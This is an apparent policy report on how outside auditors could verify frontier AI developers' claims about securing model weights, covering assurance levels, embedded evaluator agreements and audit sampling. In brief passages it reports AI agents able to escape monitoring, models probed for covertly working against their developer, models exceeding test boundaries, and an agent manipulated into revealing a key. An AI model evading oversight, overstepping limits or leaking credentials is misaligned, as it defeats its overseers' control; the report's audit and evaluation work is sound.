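- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 edition, lists regular validation by third-party auditors among its security controls. It does not fix an interval or a testing period.
- Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy planned for independent red-teaming and an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they operated effectively, without specifying that an outsider would do the audit. A rewrite in February 2026 put more weight on periodic risk reports, with outside review of the reports in some circumstances. Someone who reviews a report can find holes in its argument but may never see the storage logs.
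- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 edition, ties recommended security to RAND's levels but does not commit the company to a yearly outside audit.

A second RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that such policies draw on different standards and set different thresholds for extra security. It also noted that the policies were not legally binding. The state laws partly change that, because a company must keep any promise it copies into its statutory framework.

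### How older industries check security

Mitch and colleagues studied American security regimes in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other industries, and conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a regime needs four elements: a lead body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; verification that companies meet them; and a way to enforce them. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

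Nuclear operators need a licence, which gives their regulator the most leverage. They report performance indicators and security events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which directs inspections towards plants with repeated or serious problems. It can suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes its enforcement actions. (It also stages mock attacks on plants.)

High-risk chemical sites had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, but could choose how to meet them. Each site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan for the government to review. Officials had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, according to a 2020 review that the study cites. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce the rules.

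Health care has more than a million covered organisations, far too many to inspect routinely, so the government relies on random audits, complaints and breach reports. In the early years it mostly accepted self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures to protect electronic records. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose.

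Defence contractors could at first vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication. Many now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

These cases support outside verification, but they measure compliance rather than security. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes produced the best security because too little data on security performance was public. Hiring an outsider also doesn't guarantee a competent check. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

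Of the four elements, Illinois has verification and some enforcement, but its requirements are weak because each developer writes its own. Mitch and colleagues sketch a government-run regime for AI that would add common standards, government penetration tests and the power to suspend operations. They expect it to provide the most security of their four options and to burden industry the most.

### Should audits be compulsory?

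The main argument for making outside checks compulsory is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. If stolen weights help someone attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on other people, so the developer has too little reason to pay for protection. Competition makes this worse, since a company that slows down to secure its systems may fall behind one that doesn't. A rule that applies to every developer removes some of that disadvantage. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs a non-profit that promotes audits, told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customters might also demand them. Such demands would protect the public only to the extent that these groups' own losses matched the public's.

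The cost of an audit is a weak objection for companies above the $500 million threshold in the three states, because they spend far more than that on computing. RAND's researchers found that security rules had deterred small firms from defence work, but the threshold exempts such firms.

Weak standards are a more serious problem. A developer could pass an annual audit against an undemanding framework and advertise the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns that the industry could capture auditors and that rules could shield established companies from competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast.

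Opinions differ on whether enough auditors exist. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that accounting firms lack a method that incorporates expertise in frontier models, and that many specialist AI testers have research ties to the companies they would examine. They run an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from the profession they want to see built. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied to such doubts that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The shortage may be less severe for security than for judging whether a model is dangerous, because experienced technology auditors routinely test approvals and access lists. But judging whether those controls would stop a foreign intelligence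 service requires much rarer skills.

Audits can lead to leaks. If ten auditors joined the invented developer's 120 people with access to weights, the chance that everyone with access was trustworthy would fall from about 9% to 7%, using Nevo's illustrative figure of a 98% chance for each person. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by examining logs and settings without accessing the weights. Their notes are harder to make safe because they describe the weaknesses a thief would look for. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the auditors' systems would become a target.

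## Choosing the verifier and settling access

Before anyone tests the invented developer's six claims, the developer and the people who will rely on the result have to decide how much assurance they need, who is competent to provide it and who should pay. They also have to agree on what the verifier may see, how the verifier will protect that information and who controls publication. The level of assurance comes first because it largely determines the cost and how much access the verifier needs.

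### How much assurance is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grade how much confidence an audit of an AI developer warrants. At each level, the auditor also gets the access listed for all lower levels. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Main methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
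|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; organisation chart; written statements from the company | Auditor's own capability tests; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
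| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; comparing decision records with policy; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
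| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed large training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company; physical sites at short notice | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

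AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence but trusts that the sampled areas are representative. The assumption of no deception is harder to accept in a security audit than in a test of a model's abilities, because an employee who stole the weights has a motive to alter the records, and management might give the altered records to the auditor in good faith.

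Suppose an administrator at the invented developer transferred weights a fifth time and deleted the entry. At AAL-1, the head of infrastructure would probably tell the auditor that there had been four transfers. An AAL-2 auditor might examine the approvals for those four, find them in order and stop there. At AAL-3, the auditor could search the traffic counts and the register of disks for another copy. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have tamper-evident logs, which let anyone checking them detect a later deletion.

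Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is too weak for the six claims because it cannot reveal gaps between documents and practice, which tests of operating effectiveness are meant to find. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. A developer can adopt parts of the higher levels earlier, for example by keeping tamper-evident logs on the one system that stores its weights.

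The durations in the table are how long the auditor works, not the period the auditor examines. A four-month audit at AAL-2 could test a full year of approval records or only the settings in force during the audit. The contract therefore needs to specify both the level and the period to be examined.

### Who is competent

Testing the two-person rule requires someone who can read the settings of a large storage system, someone who can establish that a list of transfers is complete, and experienced attackers to find out whether the rule would stop a thief. Few organisations employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

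Dividing the work creates gaps. If a developer hires a security firm separately, the lead auditor has to see that firm's findings, or each may assume the other checked the training cluster. A lead auditor could also be the lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

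### What developers have agreed to so far

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer for an extended time with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders such access, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. OpenAI had already hosted a more limited pilot with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

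The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and Reuters journalists Soni and Mehraj reported its terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Both researchers had company escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities that could have let AI agents escape monitoring or restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the broad summary given to the public.

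OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The pilot therefore supports a conclusion about the system in July, but readers have only OpenAI's account of its state in October. An agreement meant to support verification over time should give the evaluator the right to return and retest.

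Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with the METR employees in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds access like an employee's. Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The German technology site appdated places Faculty in the middle tier.

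On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The company presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi sets out many of the terms and argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to.

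| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | Two people for three weeks; broad public summary; evaluators may not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Lowest tier; Anthropic must approve publication |
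| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI, November agreement | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
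| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

None of these arrangements, as announced, is meant to test whether someone could steal the weights or whether safeguards against human insiders worked. They concern model behaviour, dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of AI agents. METR's placement at Anthropic comes closest, because METR is free to report on incidents and practices, which could include a theft or a neglected access review. The summer pilot tested a safeguard against AI agents acting as insiders, but a monitor that catches every misbehaving agent might still miss an engineer who copies weights by hand. A developer that wants an opinion on the six claims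 would have to commission separate work or extend one of these agreements.

Security professionals disagree about how much a small team can do. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, one of several practitioners quoted by Global Security Mag, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because the volume of internal material would overwhelm them. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

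Krell's objection is strong against a review of everything a company does but weaker against a narrow security audit. Reviewing each of the invented developer's 10,000 access sessions for five minutes would take about 833 hours, or three and a half weeks for a team of six. Suspicious sessions would take longer, but the volume is manageable.

### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor that needs a developer's money has a reason to soften bad news. Making the fee independent of the result solves only part of the problem, because the auditor may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. Other professions therefore limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. To stay below 10%, a firm that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need more than $10 million in annual fees. A firm that audited only six leading developers, for equal fees, would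 get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

A strict limit on fees favours large firms with many other clients, and those firms are more likely to do other business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of one such firm, Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could probably afford to lose the evaluation fee, but a damaging report might also endanger the joint business, so the letter's objection applies even if the fee is small. Anthropic has conceded that standards for funding are unsettled and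 is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

METR avoids the problem of fees but still depends on developers in some ways. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. When attackers stole one of METR's keys in March 2026, they used up credits worth about $600,000 that a developer had provided free. METR received about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to its list of updates, so it could replace the credits more easily than the access, which only the developer can grant.

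Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, a practice that has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. OpenAI did choose assessors whom even a critic like thezvi considers credible. But a company that can choose its assessor can also narrow the assessor's task. OpenAI acknowledged that the METR assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

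Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. OpenAI had dismissed all three, so they are not neutral, but the limits on chat and interviews give their complaint some support.

Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues require outside payment at AAL-3 and above, and want progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company. If the invented developer's insurer appointed the auditor for a fixed three years, the developer could not replace a firm that reported the nine days in August.

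### What the verifier may see

To test the six claims, a verifier needs to see the records each claim specifies and talk to the people who run the systems. It rarely needs readable weights or training methods. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR. Of these exclusions, only legal privilege could seriously limit a security audit. If the developer's lawyers ran the investigation into a suspected theft, the verifier might not be able to see the most important records of the year. The access agreement should oblige the developer to hand over the underlying facts, such as dates and system logs, even if the lawyers' advice stays private.

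Private interviews with staff also matter, because an engineer may be the only person willing to say that colleagues share a login. METR has asked developers to allow such interviews. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish information from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm. An assessor working under similar terms would need to look for evidence of the shared login in the access records.

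Disputes over access can use up the time set aside for testing. Brundage and colleagues propose escalating them quickly to an independent mediator. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. If the invented developer would not release its traffic counts, the auditor should decline to support the claim that no other large volume of data went out, even if the approval records looked clean.

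### The verifier as a route for leaks

METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year in an August update. In one, in March, a researcher without sensitive access ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server's login page failed, leaving it open to the internet. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal a key and used it for three weeks. METR missed the theft because it was accustomed to heavy usage and spurious errors.

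In May attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently seeking access to advanced models. During the same period METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database containing some sensitive model data. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information to attackers.

METR (2026) reported in an account of its confidentiality measures that it had a SOC 2 Type 1 certification by February. A Type 1 report assesses the design of controls at a single date, so it could not show whether staff followed the rules in March. A developer should ask its verifier for a Type 2 report, which tests whether controls worked over a period, and the public should want one from the developer for the same reason.

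Verifiers' tests can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of security tests at two outside testing partners.

METR's measures show how a careful verifier can protect confidential information. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the output of the model being evaluated. Staff sign in with physical security keys or their equivalent, and most services accept only approved devices. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. After the incidents, METR separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and made its credentials expire sooner.

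Developers add their own restrictions, such as the escorts and on-site devices in the OpenAI pilot. They worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, a risk that is greater when one evaluator works for several companies, as METR does. Merging companies handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. An evaluator could likewise assign separate teams to competing developers and bar staff from moving directly between them.

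These restrictions have a drawback. A developer can monitor the devices it issues, so an insider in its security department might learn which sessions the verifier planned to examine. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that keep the developer from observing or influencing tests. In a simple arrangement, the verifier keeps its test plan on its own machines and the developer's records stay on the developer's. Technical methods could eventually protect both sides. Researchers have tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only on small systems outside production.

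A developer's claims about who has access should also cover embedded evaluators. OpenAI's November assessors may receive model checkpoints and source code. If the hypothetical developer gave outsiders the same access, it would have to add them to its list of 120 eligible people and include them in the weekly reviews.

### Who controls publication

Developers have a better case for redacting security findings than for redacting most other findings, since a precise account of an unrepaired flaw would help a thief. But a company can also use redaction to hide embarrassing findings. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

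The terms of METR's agreements vary widely. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They stated in their post, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the text. A similar statement opens METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. In the summer pilot, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. At Anthropic, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted content.

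A statement about redactions places almost no burden on an honest developer and lets readers know whether the missing material mattered. The lack of one in the summer pilot is therefore a weakness, even though METR and Redwood expected more openness in future evaluations. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

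The verifier could publish a result for each of the six claims and keep the technical detail for the board and, where the law allows, a regulator. For example, it could report that the approval rule was off for nine days in August. That is enough detail for customers, and it is of little use to a thief once the rule is back on.

### When to rely on the developer's internal audit

Many large companies have an internal audit department that checks other departments' work. Brundage and colleagues do not regard such departments as independent enough to give credible assurance on their own. An outside verifier can still use their work. Accountants routinely do so if the internal auditors report to the board instead of the managers they examine, have the skills for the task and follow a documented method. The outside auditor then repeats some of the internal auditors' tests and remains responsible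 for the audit opinion.

An outside verifier at the invented developer might rely on internal audit to help sort the 10,000 access sessions, after repeating some of that work and getting the same results. The verifier would gain little from relying on internal audit for the four transfers or the 52 weekly reviews, which it can check itself. It should not rely on internal audit where the answer depends on judgement, such as whether the August gap was serious, or where the internal auditors could have caused the problem. For example, if they hold administrator accounts on the storage system, they could have copied the weights.

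Internal auditors have the advantage of being there all year, so they may have recorded the August shutdown as it happened, months before an outsider arrived. The verifier should ask for every report the auditors wrote about the weight systems during the period, including drafts that management disputed. It should then compare the list of reports with the audit department's annual plan to see whether any planned review never took place.

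## Testing whether controls worked throughout the period

An accountant who signs a Type 2 report must draw a conclusion about the whole period, mostly from records the organisation made before the accountant arrived. Auditors have a settled procedure for this, and the invented developer could apply it to all six claims. But their usual sample sizes are a poor fit, because they suit controls that can fail occasionally without much harm.

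In the United States, auditors follow standards from the AICPA. One of them, AT-C 205, covers tests of controls, sampling, the reliability of information the organisation supplies, and events after the period, according to O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*. HKICPA's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2021), the Hong Kong accountancy institute's edition of the international standard for Type 2 reports, describes the steps in more detail. It covers suppliers whose controls affect their customers' financial accounts, but the steps also work for security controls. Two published Type 2 reports show how auditors apply the standards: ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on a British cloud-hosting company, and minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report*, on a software-analytics firm.

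### Fixing the period and the items to test

HKICPA expects a Type 2 report to cover at least six months, but accepts a shorter period if, for example, the system hasn't been running that long. The examiner needs new evidence for each report and can't test a control less because it passed every test last year, though deviations last year can justify more testing.

Some controls leave no record, such as a guard searching the bags of people leaving a data centre for disks. The examiner has to watch these controls operate at several points in the year, so the developer should appoint the examiner before January. An examiner hired in December would also depend on the logs that had survived. If the developer deleted session logs after 90 days, most of the year's evidence would be gone.

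The examiner then decides what counts as one item. The developer held 52 weekly access reviews, but if all 120 people stayed on the list, the reviewers made 6,240 decisions about who should keep access. An examiner who counts each review as an item would check that it took place, but might pass a review in which the manager overlooked someone who had left, a mistake that checking individual decisions could reveal. If a colleague must approve each of the 10,000 access sessions before it opens, one item is one session, and a deviation is a session that opened without a valid approval.

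### Proving the list complete

The developer supplies the list of 10,000 sessions, and a thief's session is the one most likely to be missing from it. Checking listed sessions for approvals can't reveal an unlisted one, so the examiner has to start from a separate source and check whether sessions recorded there are on the list. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide to auditing US government bodies, gives the example of a shipping log. To check whether an organisation has left sales out of its accounts, the auditor picks shipments from the log and looks for the matching bills. Starting from the bills could reveal invented sales but not omitted ones.

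The developer's equivalent of the shipping log could be the storage system's record of each time it decrypted a weight file. Every decryption should fall within a listed session. If 140 do not, automatic backups might explain 130 of them, but the examiner should not draw a sample until the developer has explained the other ten.

minware's auditor describes four checks on any list that a client's system produces. The auditor inspects the source, reads the query that generated the list, compares the list with the source data, and looks for odd gaps in sequence or timing, using whichever combination the data allow. For weights, the query deserves particular attention. A filter that leaves out automated accounts would also remove every session that a thief ran under one. A gap in the numbering, say from session 7,431 to session 7,460, would suggest that someone had deleted records. But a session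 that the source system never recorded would pass all four checks, and only a second source could reveal it.

The two sources also have to be independent in practice. If one administrator can edit both logs, or if the August move interrupted both, they may omit the same sessions and still match. A record kept by another team reduces this risk, as do tamper-evident logs.

### Four ways to test a control

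Auditors test controls by inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection (reading records and settings) and re-performance (carrying out the control themselves). For the weekly access review, the examiner could ask the research operations manager how she decides who keeps access, sit in on one review, and read the records of all 52. The examiner could also repeat one week's review using the personnel department's list and compare the results. Repeating the review is the best way to check whether the manager's decisions were right. Sitting in on one is weak evidence about the rest of the year, since everyone present knows the examiner is watching.

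HKICPA does not accept inquiry alone as a test of whether a control operated, and the ANS Group report shows why. The company required staff to acknowledge the employee handbook every year. The auditor asked the head of compliance about this and read the handbook, and noted no exceptions from either test. But when the auditor looked for the signed forms of 25 current employees, none of them had acknowledged the handbook.

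Controls that software enforces need less repeated testing, because a program handles identical requests the same way until someone changes it. HKICPA allows an examiner to treat a test of such a control's design and installation as evidence that it operated, depending on how well the organisation controlled changes to the program. The developer's two-person rule for transfers is one such control. If the storage system blocks a copy that has only one approval, and the history of its settings is complete, the examiner has better evidence than a stack of approval forms would provide. The examiner needs the settings history because it would show the nine-day shutdown in August.

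### How much a clean sample proves

Linford & Co, a firm that performs SOC 2 audits, describes four ways to select sessions when an examiner can't check them all. The examiner can pick sessions with random numbers, take every 400th session to get 25 out of 10,000, choose haphazardly without any tool, or test a block of consecutive sessions.

The calculations below require random selection. A block of sessions from December would miss August, and people who pick haphazardly have habits they don't notice. Linford & Co recommends sample sizes that should give at least 90% confidence and suggests random or haphazard selection for one of them, but a confidence level can't be calculated for a haphazard sample. The examiner should draw the random numbers, and only after the developer has handed over the full list, so that nobody can alter the chosen records beforehand.

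Suppose that a fraction *p* of all sessions lacked approval. A session picked at random then has an approval with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such sessions all have approvals with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean sample becomes less likely. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

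For 25 sessions, the bound is 11.3%. Twenty-five clean results cannot rule out a rate of missing approvals that high, but the bound is not an estimate of the likely rate. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a quick approximation of the bound, here 12%.

If the examiner finds one deviation, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one as well as none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The table gives the bounds for three sample sizes, with the equivalent number of the developer's 10,000 sessions in brackets. For samples with no deviations, the formula matches the tables in the AICPA's *Audit Sampling* guide, which McGraw Hill reproduces, to one decimal place. The figures for one deviation come from those tables.

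| Random sample | Upper bound with no deviations | Upper bound with one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% (1,130 sessions) | 17.7% (1,770 sessions) |
| 60 | 4.9% (490 sessions) | 7.7% (770 sessions) |
| 200 | 1.5% (150 sessions) | 2.4% (240 sessions) |

One deviation raises each bound by more than half. An examiner who finds one in a sample of 60 would have to extend the sample to nearly 100, with no further deviations, to get the bound back below 5%.

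Auditors commonly accept samples too small to rule out surprisingly high failure rates. GAO/CIGIE guidance sets a minimum of 45 items for a sample that tests controls. If all 45 pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 6.5%, or with 90% confidence that it is at most 5%. If a developer had 10,000 sessions that required approval, a 5% failure rate would mean that 500 of them lacked it.

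Linford & Co describes a procedure that starts with 25 items. One deviation extends the sample to 40, a second extends it to 60, and a third means that the control has failed. In the AICPA's tables for 90% confidence, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 8.8% for no deviations in 25 items, 9.4% for one in 40, and 8.7% for two in 60. A control can therefore pass when the examiner has ruled out only deviation rates of roughly 10% or more, or about 1,000 in 10,000 sessions.

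Giving the control another chance to pass after each deviation also weakens the test. If exactly 10% of sessions lacked approval, a fixed sample of 25 sessions would contain no deviations about 7% of the time. Under the three-stage procedure, the control would pass about 12% of the time, even if two deviations in the first 25 counted as an immediate failure. These rates may be acceptable for security training, the firm's example. They are much harder to defend for access to weights, because someone could copy the weights in a single unapproved session.

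### Looking for ten sessions in 10,000

The developer would presumably like to claim that approvals were almost never missing. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 sessions lacked approval. A random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including any particular session, so the examiner would find at least one of the ten only about 2.5% of the time (1 − 0.9975¹⁰). A sample of 60 raises this to about 6%, and a sample of 200 to about 18%.

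To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of *k* unapproved sessions among *N*, the examiner needs to sample about *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)) sessions. If ten of 10,000 sessions were unapproved, that would be about 2,590. Finding none in a sample of that size would support the claim that fewer than ten sessions lacked approval. If only one was unapproved, the examiner would need to sample 9,500, so it makes sense to check all 10,000.

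A failure that affects many sessions is easier to find. If the August shutdown also disabled session approvals, around 250 sessions opened without them. A sample of 25 sessions would still miss all 250 about 53% of the time, a sample of 60 about 22% of the time, and a sample of 200 less than 1% of the time. An examiner who read the settings history would find the shutdown without sampling.

### What to do with a deviation

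HKICPA allows examiners to replace a sampled item when the test doesn't apply to it. If the test applies but the examiner can't carry it out, for instance because a record is missing, the item counts as a deviation. Without that rule, an organisation could improve its results by losing records that show a control failed.

| What the examiner finds | How to classify it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
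| The engineer cancelled the session before it opened | The test doesn't apply, so draw a replacement | Storage records, to confirm that it never opened |
| The developer cannot produce the approval | Deviation | Other approvals from the same system and week |
| A colleague approved the session 20 minutes after it opened | Deviation | Every session, for late approvals |
| An engineer used an emergency override at 3 a.m. | Deviation, unless the written control allows overrides | Every override in the year |
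| The approver was on a flight at the time | Deviation, and possibly a stolen login | Everything that the account approved |

The examiner next investigates the cause of each deviation, because deviations with the same effect can have very different implications. An engineer who forgot to ask for approval on a busy night may have done it only once, whereas a software update that turned off approval requests would have affected everyone who used the system. The examiner may conclude that the deviations fall within an acceptable rate, that the control needs more testing, or that it did not operate effectively.

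HKICPA requires a high degree of certainty before an examiner treats a deviation as an anomaly, and expects genuine anomalies to be extremely rare, though management will often argue that a deviation was a one-off. Under a similar GAO/CIGIE rule for accounting errors, an auditor who wants to exclude an error needs highly persuasive evidence that it is unrepresentative, must test whether the same type of error exists elsewhere, and must get the audit director's approval.

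A control can fail completely without changing the examiner's overall opinion. In the ANS Group examination, all 25 employees sampled had failed to acknowledge the handbook. Applying the same formula to failures instead of passes, the examiner could be 95% confident that at least 89% of staff had not acknowledged it. The examiner still concluded that the company's controls had operated effectively "in all material respects". That is defensible for a handbook, since other controls protect the customers' data. The same leniency would not be defensible for transfers of weights, so the developer should agree with the examiner beforehand that a single unapproved transfer means the claim was false.

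In the same report, the auditor recorded no exceptions in "a sample" for several tests on new employees but didn't state the sample's size, so a reader can't tell whether the bound is 10% or 50%. A developer's report should include the population size, sample size and selection method for each test, which would take one line per test.

### Testing every record by machine

Access sessions and their approvals are both recorded digitally, so the developer's examiner doesn't need to sample them. A short program can compare all 10,000 sessions with their approvals. It checks that each session has an approval, that someone other than the requester gave it before the session opened, that this person was eligible to approve on that date, and that the approval covered the files the engineer opened. If the records are accurate and complete, the program will find every unapproved session, whether there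 are ten or only one.

With full testing, the examiner concentrates on the exceptions. If the program flagged 300 sessions, most might have harmless causes, such as clocks that disagreed by a few seconds or an engineer whose account name had changed. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, compared with 833 hours to review every session by hand. The examiner should take the data directly from the source systems and test the program before relying on it. One way to test it is to add 20 false records with known faults to a copy of the data and check whether the program flags them all.

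Testing every record removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but three kinds of failure remain.

An insider who knows a colleague's password can approve their own request, and the record will look genuine. To detect this, the examiner can compare approvals with building entry logs and records of staff leave, or ask approvers in private whether they remember a particular request.

The program can only match sessions that some system recorded. If an administrator opened the weights through a maintenance tool that bypasses the approval system, the session won't be among the 10,000. The main protection against this is the comparison with the storage system's decryption record, which the examiner can also run on every decryption.

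An approver might accept access requests without considering them. Suppose one approver accepted 2,400 requests during the year, refused none, and typically took four seconds. These figures suggest that the approver wasn't reading the requests, but the requests might also have been routine and obviously justified. The examiner could ask an experienced engineer to read a random sample and judge whether each request gave a good enough reason for access. If all 60 requests in a sample did, the examiner could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 4.9% of the approver's requests lacked a good enough reason.

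Sampling is the right method for that last test because each judgement takes a skilled person's time. The developer's examiner should use a program to check any rule that can be applied exactly, and use samples for questions of judgement or for evidence that exists only on paper. Writing the program is worth the effort because even one unapproved session matters.

### Controls that rarely operate

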